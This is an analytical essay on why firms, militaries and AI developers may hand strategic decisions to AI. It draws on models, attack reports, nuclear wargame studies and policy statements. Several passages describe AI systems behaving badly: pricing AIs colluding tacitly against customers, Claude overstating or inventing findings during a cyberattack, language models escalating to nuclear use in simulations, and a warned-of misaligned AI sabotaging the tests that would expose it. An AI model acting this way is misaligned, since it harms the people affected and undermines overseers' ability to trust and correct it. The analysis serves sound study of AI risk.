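| 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |

At the start, each AI expects a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 and 778 from producing 30. Both choose 22.5 and earn about 1,013, ignoring random noise in the price. Because that is more than they expected, they have no reason to experiment, so neither discovers that it could earn 1,125 by switching to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5. If both switched, they would earn less. Their ignorance therefore leads them to collude without any agreement or threat, which makes both firms richer but means customers pay 55 instead of 40.

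The result depends on the AIs' starting beliefs, which Neshenko and Ryall chose to make the logic clear. If both had started out expecting, say, 850 from producing 30, they would have produced 30, earned about 900 and stayed there, missing the more profitable alternative. The proof also assumes that the link between choices and outcomes never changes, and it sets no limit on how long the market takes to settle. A real market might change before its AIs finish learning how it works.

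A manager could break the lock-in by adding a business model that wasn't on the AI's list. This restarts the learning, but the manager may have good reason not to do it. In slightly simplified notation, searching for a new, cheaper way of working pays only if

*h* × *D* × (2*w* − 1) × *S* > *K* + *h* × (1 − *D*) × *V*

*h* is the probability that the search succeeds, and *S* is the present value of all the savings it would bring. *D* is how much a payment is worth today if it arrives after the market has settled again. The market returns to comfortable profits with probability *w*, and otherwise becomes fiercely competitive. *K* is the cost of the search and the disruption, and *V* is the value of carrying on as before.

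People have less reason to interfere with an AI the better it has done. If *h* = 50%, *D* = 0.81, *w* = 80% and *S* = 10, the left side is about 2.4. When *V* is 100, the right side is at least 9.5, so the manager leaves the AI alone even if *K* is zero. When *V* is 20, searching is worthwhile if *K* is below about 0.5.

The exact threshold is less reliable than its direction. The formula assumes that the firm earns nothing while the market settles, which exaggerates the cost of intervening. It also understates the danger of a price war, because it only subtracts *S*, while the paper describes profits falling almost to zero.

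In the model, people can also sense when the list of options is missing something, but AI can't. Neshenko and Ryall support this with research on AI's weaknesses published up to 2024, and they leave open whether the difference will last. If it does, the next advantage in a market where every firm has delegated would go to whoever still had people able to think of a new business model. They expect such a business model to come from new entrants, or from firms whose cheap capital lets them wait. A cautious firm might then overtake rivals that had pulled ahead of it. But every firm in the model delegates from the start, so the model doesn't show whether a cautious firm would survive until then.

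### Short leads that win something permanent

A short lead can still decide a contest if the leader uses it to win something that rivals can't take back, such as a company that only one bidder can buy. A technical standard can also outlast its backer's advantage, because everyone builds around it. Jedlička's example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railways over track width.

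In the two-firm game, suppose that going first raises a firm's chance of winning such a prize by *p*, and that the prize adds *W* to its earnings every year from then on. Delegating first then pays if

3*d* + *pW* > *L* + (1 − *d*)*E*

With a three-month lead and *E* at zero, the firm would delegate only if *L* was below 0.07. If going first also brings an extra 25% chance of a prize worth 8 a year, the limit rises to about 2.07. Almost all of the incentive then comes from the prize, so the limit would barely change if rivals caught up in six weeks instead of three months.

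*p* should include only the added chance of winning that comes from delegating. If the firm would have been just as likely to win with AI advice and a quick decision by its board, *p* is zero. Winning can also be a mistake, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one that most overestimated the value of what was for sale. An AI that wins more auctions may be overpaying more often. The permanence that makes the prize attractive also prevents the firm from undoing a bad purchase. Short leads therefore make it most tempting to delegate irreversible decisions, which the cautious order leaves until last.

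## Does the pressure come from speed or from better judgment?

A firm that wants to win a prize before its rival may have two reasons to stop asking a person for approval. Approval may take so long that the rival wins first (speed pressure), or the person may make the decision worse (judgment pressure).

A simple formula separates them. Suppose a decision loses half its value every *h* units of time that it waits. Review takes a time *t* and changes the decision's value by a proportion *g*, so a *g* of 0.1 means that review makes the decision 10% more valuable, and a negative *g* means that it does harm. Then

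value with review / value without review = (1 + *g*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The term with *g* measures judgment and the term with *h* measures speed. Removing the person gives an advantage when the product of the two terms is less than 1.

### What a delay costs

| Decision | Half-life | Length of review | Value lost by waiting | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trade | 1 second | 10 seconds | 99.9% | More than 1,000-fold |
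| Cutting off a hacked computer | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| An acquisition | 60 days | 1 day | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Firms that race over fractions of a second let software place their orders because no reviewer could make a trade a thousand times more valuable, which is what it would take to make up for the delay. The cyber defender has a real choice, because a minute's thought could easily improve the response by 7%, enough to offset the lost minute. The directors considering the acquisition can make up for a day's delay by improving the deal by a little over 1%.

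The half-lives for the trade and the acquisition are invented, and the defender's ten-minute half-life is a guess based on how fast intruders move. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system (the "breakout time"), and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports an average of 34 minutes from another security company, ReliaQuest. Both companies' figures imply an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. A defender with a ten-minute half-life who waits 29 minutes keeps only 13% of the value of acting at once, and a one-minute review would be too slow to stop the fastest intruder.

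AI isn't the only cause of this speed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that criminals who break into a network now pass access to a second group after a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which better cooperation between criminals could explain without any AI. Some attacks are slow. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, found that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long espionage operations. A defender who discovers a spy after two weeks can usually take an hour to decide what to do.

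The acquisition figure assumes that review takes one day, and many boards take longer. If directors need two weeks to find a date, the loss rises to 15%. But the company can avoid the extra loss by meeting sooner, without giving AI any authority. The formula also doesn't apply when there is a fixed deadline. If bids are due on Friday, the delay does no harm unless the review runs past Friday, when the company can no longer bid.

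Speed is therefore rarely a good reason to remove the person from a single strategic decision. The main exception is a decision like responding to a missile warning, where leaders may have only minutes. Even in war, AI doesn't always shorten the time available. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that autonomous systems could push armies to fight faster, but could also give leaders more time by providing near real-time information about an enemy's forces. A board that feels it must let AI choose its acquisitions probably believes that its own judgment adds nothing.

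### Long chains and fast rivals

Small delays add up when each decision has to wait for the one before it. If a project's value halves every 60 days and each step waits a day for review, the project loses 21% of its value over 20 consecutive steps and half over 60. A firm can avoid most of this loss by reviewing only the steps it can't undo. If there are three of those among the 60, the loss falls to 3.4%.

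When AI speeds up the rest of an operation, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attacker whose AI agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human operators about two weeks. If the attacker spent two hours making decisions, that would be 0.6% of a two-week operation but 20% of a ten-hour one. The pressure for speed can therefore grow even if people are no slower than before.

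A rival may also act many times between human meetings. Suppose a company's directors update its plan every 30 days, while a rival's AI updates its plan daily. If a plan loses half its value every 60 days, the company's plan averages 85% of its initial value and the rival's averages 99%. If a plan loses half its value every week, the averages are 32% and 95%. The number of updates matters less than how fast the market changes, and a rival that updates its plan 30 times while the market stays the same gains very little.

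But the rival's moves can themselves change the market. If two pricing agents answer each other with a 1% cut every day, prices are 26% lower after a month, and the two companies are in a price war that no director chose. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes a military version of this problem, in which a larger number of cyberattacks, none bolder than today's, could drive a country to respond with force. Limiting the size of each move won't stop small delegated decisions from adding up to a strategic one, so a board that wants to keep control of strategy also needs to limit the total change the AI can make before the next meeting.

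### What attackers have handed over

Cyber operations are a good place to look for speed pressure because the two sides are adversaries and minutes matter. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. AI did 80–90% of the tactical work at several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as starting to exploit a weakness or using stolen passwords.

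These approvals took little time. In one example, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review for every 1 to 4 hours of AI work, and in another, 5 to 20 minutes for every 2 to 6 hours. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, review took 3% to 6% as long as the AI's work. Removing the person would have saved little time unless the AI often had to wait for someone to return to the keyboard, and these figures don't seem to include such waits. The AI's judgment didn't give the attackers much reason to drop the reviews either. They needed to check its work because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

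Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks from December 2025 to August 2026. AI carried out or coordinated most of them, while people set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. In Unit 42's case too, the attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. One group in Anthropic's report, whose methods match those of Russian state espionage, delegated more. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it. The agents could check this work themselves, since a security product either flags a file or doesn't.

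Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that by November 2026 some attackers had automated an entire intrusion. People built the system and decided to turn it on, but they took no part in any stage of the intrusion itself. When a software maker published a security fix, the system compared the old and new code to identify the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. Speed pressure plausibly explains the automation, because such an attack loses value as potential victims install the fix. The attackers gave up some stealth for this speed, since the tools left conspicuous traces.

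Attacks like these can work. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These five cases are weak evidence of the usual success rate, because victims may never notice an attack that fails.

Attackers have mainly delegated decisions that the AI can check within minutes and that do them little harm if they go wrong. The serious harm falls on their victims. For the attackers, this is close to a cautious order in which to delegate decisions, and none of these cases shows an AI choosing what a state or criminal group should try to achieve. Defenders have more to lose from a mistake. Lohn notes that they have to keep systems running for the people who depend on them, while attackers mainly need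 to avoid discovery, collateral damage and unintended escalation. Defenders have accordingly been careful. Sandle (2026), in *Can businesses trust autonomous AI to defend them from cyber threats?*, reports that almost half of the organisations in a survey by the security firm Flashpoint were using or testing AI agents for threat intelligence, but that security leaders seemed reluctant to give them unrestricted autonomy.

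### Fear of what a rival has delegated

Lohn thinks AI will do little to speed up cyber tactics that already run at network speed, such as scanning a network, but can greatly speed up slow technical work, such as finding flaws in software. Operations and strategy are slow because people and bureaucracies have to weigh complicated interests. He argues that their pace depends mainly on brazenness and willingness to delegate. An organisation may therefore delegate these decisions because it fears its adversary will gain an advantage by doing so. This fear may do more to bring AI into strategic decisions than any advance in AI's abilities. In the two-firm game too, a rumour about the rival can be enough to make a firm delegate, even if neither firm's AI has improved.

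Lohn's argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements. He reviewed the literature and reasoned about how AI might change each part of cyber conflict, and he calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question either. The attackers had simpler motives for using AI, since it made their work faster and cheaper, and the reports don't show anyone delegating to AI because they feared a rival's.

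Fear is easier to find among defenders. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attacker who used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. It quotes a warning from Google that criminals will move towards attacks "faster than we can respond to". Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 tells organisations that they need to match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Both warnings may be right, but both companies sell security products and benefit if customers believe them.

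A firm that worries about a rival's speed can check how much that speed matters. It can time its own reviews, estimate how quickly its decisions lose value, and work out what a faster rival could gain, which may be less than the firm expected. Lohn doubts that even full delegation to a superhuman AI would remove all the delay from strategic decisions, because the AI would still have to find out what the people affected want, and they often disagree or haven't said. It is much harder for the firm to test whether the rival's AI has better judgment when nobody can score the decision.

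### Why the remedies differ

Rules that slow everyone down can relieve the pressure to decide quickly. American securities rules, for example, require a company that makes a public offer for another's shares to keep the offer open for at least 20 business days. The target company's directors can spend several of those days on review without losing the chance to respond, so an AI's ability to answer in a minute gives them little advantage.

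Criminals won't obey a waiting period, so cyber defenders have to gain time in other ways. Unit 42 recommends automatic responses that revoke passwords and isolate accounts as soon as an attack appears. This delegates a decision that a person can reverse, and gives people time to make the harder ones. If isolating a system stretches the half-life of a decision's value from ten minutes to ten hours, an hour of review loses 7% of that value instead of 98%. However, a false alarm locks employees out of their work.

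Defenders can also require approval before a change takes effect. The attacker in Unit 42's case tried to plant backdoors in the files that configured the victim's cloud systems, but branch protection stopped this. Branch protection blocks changes to the main version of a company's code until they meet set conditions, such as approval by a second person. Slow approval doesn't help the attacker, who has to wait for it.

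None of this changes *g*. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an AI's errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its good decisions:

| AI alone | AI with review |
|---|---|
| 80% right | 88.4% right |
| 90% right | 93.2% right |
| 98% right | 97.0% right |

The review makes decisions worse on average once the AI is right more than about 96% of the time, however long everyone has to decide. Real reviewers might improve with better tools, and a review can still be worth keeping if it catches a few disastrous errors. But if people's judgment stays the same while AI improves, the pressure from better judgment grows. A waiting period could add to that pressure, because an AI can do far more analysis in 20 days than a board can.

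When decisions can be scored, a firm facing pressure from AI's better judgment can measure whether its reviewers help and keep only those who do. If AI does better without reviewers on checkable and reversible decisions, delegating those decisions fits the cautious order. Firms can't make this comparison for unverifiable decisions, so only a rule requiring a person to decide would keep rivals from delegating them. If AI keeps improving, firms bound by that rule will have increasing reason to think it costs them money and to let the approval become a formality.

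## Will states hand military and nuclear decisions to AI to avoid falling behind?

Armed forces want faster and better decisions, and a country that loses a war may not get a second chance. How much they hand over to AI depends on the type of decision. With tactical autonomy, a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. With decision support, software sorts intelligence or proposes options, and a commander decides. Authority over escalation is the power to widen a war, up to launching nuclear weapons.

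| | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical autonomy | A drone finds a tank and attacks it | Some weapons can do this, and US policy permits it |
| Decision support | Software sorts possible targets for the next day's strikes | Heavy use in the 2026 Iran war |
| Authority over escalation | Whether to answer an attack with nuclear weapons | Seven of the nine nuclear powers say people will stay in control |

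### Weapons that choose their own targets

Armed forces delegated some tactical decisions to machines decades before language models existed. Guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for approval, because the ship may have only seconds to respond. Jamming is a newer reason to delegate, because a drone steered by radio is useless once the enemy blocks the signal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that more autonomy makes drones less vulnerable to jamming. A person can't approve a drone's actions while its signal is blocked, so an army that insists on human approval loses the use of drones that an enemy without that rule could keep flying.

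American policy allows autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons, but nobody has to approve each target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If a soldier sends a drone to a square on the map and it picks a truck there, officials could disagree about whether that was a human decision or an autonomous attack.

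The Pentagon is also reorganising itself around autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the highest level of headquarters that directs forces. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command wouldn't by itself delegate decisions to AI, but its officers would probably ask for more authority for the weapons they command.

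Tactical autonomy only partly fits the cautious order. An army can often see within minutes whether a drone hit what it aimed at, and one mistake rarely loses a war. But nobody can reverse a death, and when a drone kills the wrong people, most of the harm falls on them rather than on the army that sent it. That keeps *L* small, so the pressure to delegate is strong.

In February 2026 the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using, partly over autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them. This is an argument for waiting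 until the AI is reliable, not for a ban. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force, so it may not have given the department what Anthropic had refused. But one supplier can't make a government proceed cautiously if another will sell it a similar model without the same limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the limits should be set by law, not left to the Pentagon or Silicon Valley alone.

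### Advice that commanders stop questioning

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) describes how American and Israeli forces used AI in the war with Iran to help track hundreds of thousands of moving parts, both their own forces and possible targets. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. At that pace, a careful review of every target would have needed a very large staff. The pace doesn't prove that people approved strikes without thinking, because many teams work in parallel and planners had surely picked some targets before the war.

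In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the political scientist James Johnson expects militaries to go from taking AI's advice to letting it decide strategy. He argues that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, grows as software proves reliable. Experts he cites expected AI to play wargames at a superhuman level by 2040. Once it can, Johnson expects planners to see its decisions as equal to a person's or better, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. Officers may then obey it as they would obey a superior.

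Johnson doubts that keeping a person in the loop solves this. People who share a task with a machine tend to treat it as a teammate and put in less effort, as they do when working in a group of people. US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft in 2003.

Evidence supports the early steps of this argument, but the last ones are a forecast. A Patriot crew has seconds to judge one aircraft, while a general planning a campaign has days and a staff who may disagree. The aircraft test with West Point cadets gave some evidence that military training might slow the shift of decisions to AI, but the cadets also deferred more to an AI they knew was well tested, as Johnson would expect.

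AI advice could also influence nuclear decisions indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worries about the intelligence and conventional systems around them. For example, an analyst might base an assessment on a language model's summary of reports of enemy troop movements. A president could then weigh nuclear options without knowing that a model had influenced the assessment. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

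He also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to people. The command can do both if AI saves time on analysis and leaders spend that time thinking. If leaders decide sooner instead, they'll have less chance to notice a mistake.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that haven't said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the other seven statements, and their wording differs:

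- The United States said in May 2026 that it would always keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
- Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in promising human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.
- China agreed with the United States in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
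- Russia said in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role.
- India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control.
- Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear power to endorse it.

The American, British and French promises cover both the decision and the information leaders receive. None of the seven promises restricts how heavily a leader may rely on AI advice. A president who always approved an AI's recommendation would in effect have delegated the decision without breaking any of these promises. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association says that the major nuclear powers aren't discussing how to put the principle into practice,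 and outsiders would struggle to verify it anyway.

### Threats that nobody can take back

A government could also automate a launch to show its enemy that nobody will reconsider. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

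Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this to automated launch. An enemy should respect a threat if

chance of launch × damage from the launch > value of crossing the line

A leader who threatens another nuclear power has a strong reason not to follow through, because the enemy would strike back. The enemy knows this and may put the chance of a launch close to zero. A computer doesn't take retaliation into account unless somebody programs it to, so automating the launch should raise the enemy's estimate.

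The closest historical case is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once leaders switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

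On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the final decision to a person. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it wasn't much of a public commitment, because a commitment can't influence an opponent who doesn't know about it. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. It may even have given leaders a reason to wait, because they didn't have to launch on an unconfirmed warning to be sure of striking back.

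Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment theory in three experiments in Britain, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In one version of this threat, he would decide on the launch himself, and in the other, AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. Members of the public saw one version, and the MPs saw both.

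In the first experiment, people put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide. When the threat was automated, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% when he would decide. The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

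The MPs' answers were less dramatic:

| | No explicit nuclear threat | Putin decides | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation didn't significantly change how likely MPs thought a nuclear strike was, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have seen it as a better excuse for backing down. Most of the effect came from the explicit nuclear threat itself, which a leader can make without automation.

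The experiments also measured only how people in the threatened country react, but a leader has to consider what happens if the enemy defies the threat. Suppose the threatening state values getting its way at 10, a nuclear war at -1,000, and a failed threat without war at 0. If a threat under human control succeeds 30% of the time and never leads to war, it is worth 3. A threat that a machine will certainly carry out is worth more only if the enemy backs down over 99.3% of the time. These numbers are invented, but worrying a few more MPs would clearly not be enough to make the automated threat the better choice.

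A state risks much less by falsely claiming to have automated the launch than by actually doing so, because no war follows if the bluff fails. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that states would have this reason to bluff, and that an honest state would struggle to prove its claim without revealing the software. In the experiments, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Real leaders would seldom have that confirmation, so the effect would probably be smaller, though they might back down even if they thought the claim was only possibly true.

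### Language models in charge of a nuclear crisis

Commitment also fails if the other side has made an irreversible commitment too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises in which language models led both rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The two sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected side knew about it. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns.

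At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
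| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. That action was a final nuclear warning in one game and tactical strikes limited to the disputed territory in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. Threats therefore worked badly between these models, though a British MP might respond differently.

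Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline, and it went from winning none of four games against other models to winning six of eight. The sample is small, and the deadlines came with different stories, so Payne can't separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories. But a defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it behaved under a deadline.

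The 95% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would choose a nuclear strike when asked once. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 47% of games would include one. To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%, which is still alarming but far lower than 95%.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked for single decisions and got far fewer strikes. They gave eight models 151 nuclear policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

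For a commander who wants advice, the inconsistency may matter more than the average. All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Staff who asked only once wouldn't see that variation. The models also chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports a test in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

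Neither study predicts what a real government would do with AI. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Every game had a winner, so a stalemate that both countries survived couldn't count as a success for both, although it might be the best result available in a real crisis. Some of the instructions also encouraged boldness, for example by telling a model that an opportunity might not come again. No people played Payne's games, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so we can't tell how much more aggressive the models are than officials would be. The models in both studies also had to choose an action themselves, whereas a real adviser could ask for more information or recommend talks.

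### Whether any government would hand over a launch

Singer argues that no government will hand nuclear decisions to AI. An AI trusted with a launch would have to withstand false data from an enemy, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces don't need AI to find them quickly. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions. Above all, Singer thinks political leaders are too self-confident to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that voters would punish an elected leader who tried.

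The legal limits he also cites are weaker than he implies. In section 1638 of its 2025 defence act, the US Congress declared a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. A later Congress or president could change that policy.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet system as a precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the deciding factor is a state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack, because a more confident state has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI.

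Suppose automatic retaliation would cut the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 0.5% to 0.3%, and a mistaken launch would be as bad as an attack. The system is then worth having only if it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mistaken launch. A country whose submarines already guarantee retaliation gains almost nothing from the system, so almost any added risk of a mistaken launch would outweigh the benefit. The gain might be much larger for a country with a few missiles in known places. But no country can measure how much the system would reduce the chance of attack or increase the chance of a mistaken launch, and past warnings have been wrong. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm.

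North Korea comes closest to the state that Rendall and colleagues have in mind. A law it adopted in 2022 requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Officers under standing orders, rather than a machine, could launch that strike. But North Korea has made the kind of threat that automation would make more believable, and it hasn't promised to keep people in control.

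Johnson expects authoritarian leaders who fear a coup to find automation attractive, because fewer officers then need access to the weapons. Singer expects authoritarian leaders to keep the decision for themselves. Both could be right if a leader automates a simple rule that he wrote himself. A system like Perimeter follows instructions without having to assess the crisis, so it avoids Singer's objection about training data, though an enemy could still fool its sensors.

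Singer's warnings also support part of the reply. He is more worried about new missiles that steer around defences and could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders with so little time have more reason to fear that an attack will kill them before they can respond, the fear that led to Perimeter. His argument is therefore strongest when applied to an AI that decides whether to start a nuclear war, and weakest when applied to automatic retaliation. It also doesn't rule out leaders taking advice from AI. A reader commenting on his essay asks whether a leader with the best adviser in history at hand would really not consult it.

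Most wars don't involve two nuclear powers, and these wars may bring AI into military decisions sooner. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct fighting between great powers. There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. A government fighting for survival may deploy AI before anyone has tested it properly. One that has lost officials and officers in a long war may also let AI take over intelligence, coordination and some decisions because it has too few people left to do the work. Without AI, nobody might make those decisions at all, which makes a high error rate easier to accept.

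Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their analysis. It depends on such states getting highly capable AI, which is easier to imagine than it was a few years ago because open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models. AI could also help the remaining staff without replacing them. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that smaller wars will speed up military competition between great powers, because these wars show what AI can do in battle. Foreign generals will see which side won, but may find it hard to tell whether it won because it let AI decide or because it had more drones.

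## Should AI developers in a race let their own systems set strategy?

AI developers may let AI set strategy before any army does, because their staff work with the most capable systems every day and a rival may be only months behind. Developers have to decide when to train a more powerful model, whether a finished one is safe to use, and whether to try to stay ahead of competitors, bargain with them or slow them down. These decisions are among the hardest to check. If a developer releases a risky model and nothing goes wrong, it can't tell whether it judged the risk correctly or got lucky.

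An AI in charge of these decisions could also hide its own mistakes. An AI that runs a developer's research helps to train its successor and design the tests that the successor must pass, whereas an AI that chooses a company's acquisitions doesn't usually prepare the accounts that could reveal a bad purchase. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety group Apollo Research, warns of a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) passes those goals to a more capable successor and sabotages the tests that would have exposed them.

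### What developers have handed over so far

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues collect figures that Anthropic has published about this:

| | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Research work | Writes over 90% of new code and "leads" 26% of research and development | Make broad requests, supervise and approve |
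| Review | Flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as suspicious | Read about 50 of them |
| Decisions | Proposes and designs some experiments | Set the overall direction and approve major training runs and releases |

The 26% figure was under 1% six months earlier. The automated monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one record in every one to two million. People control the largest decisions mostly because that is current practice. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of the work, but it hasn't said which ones.

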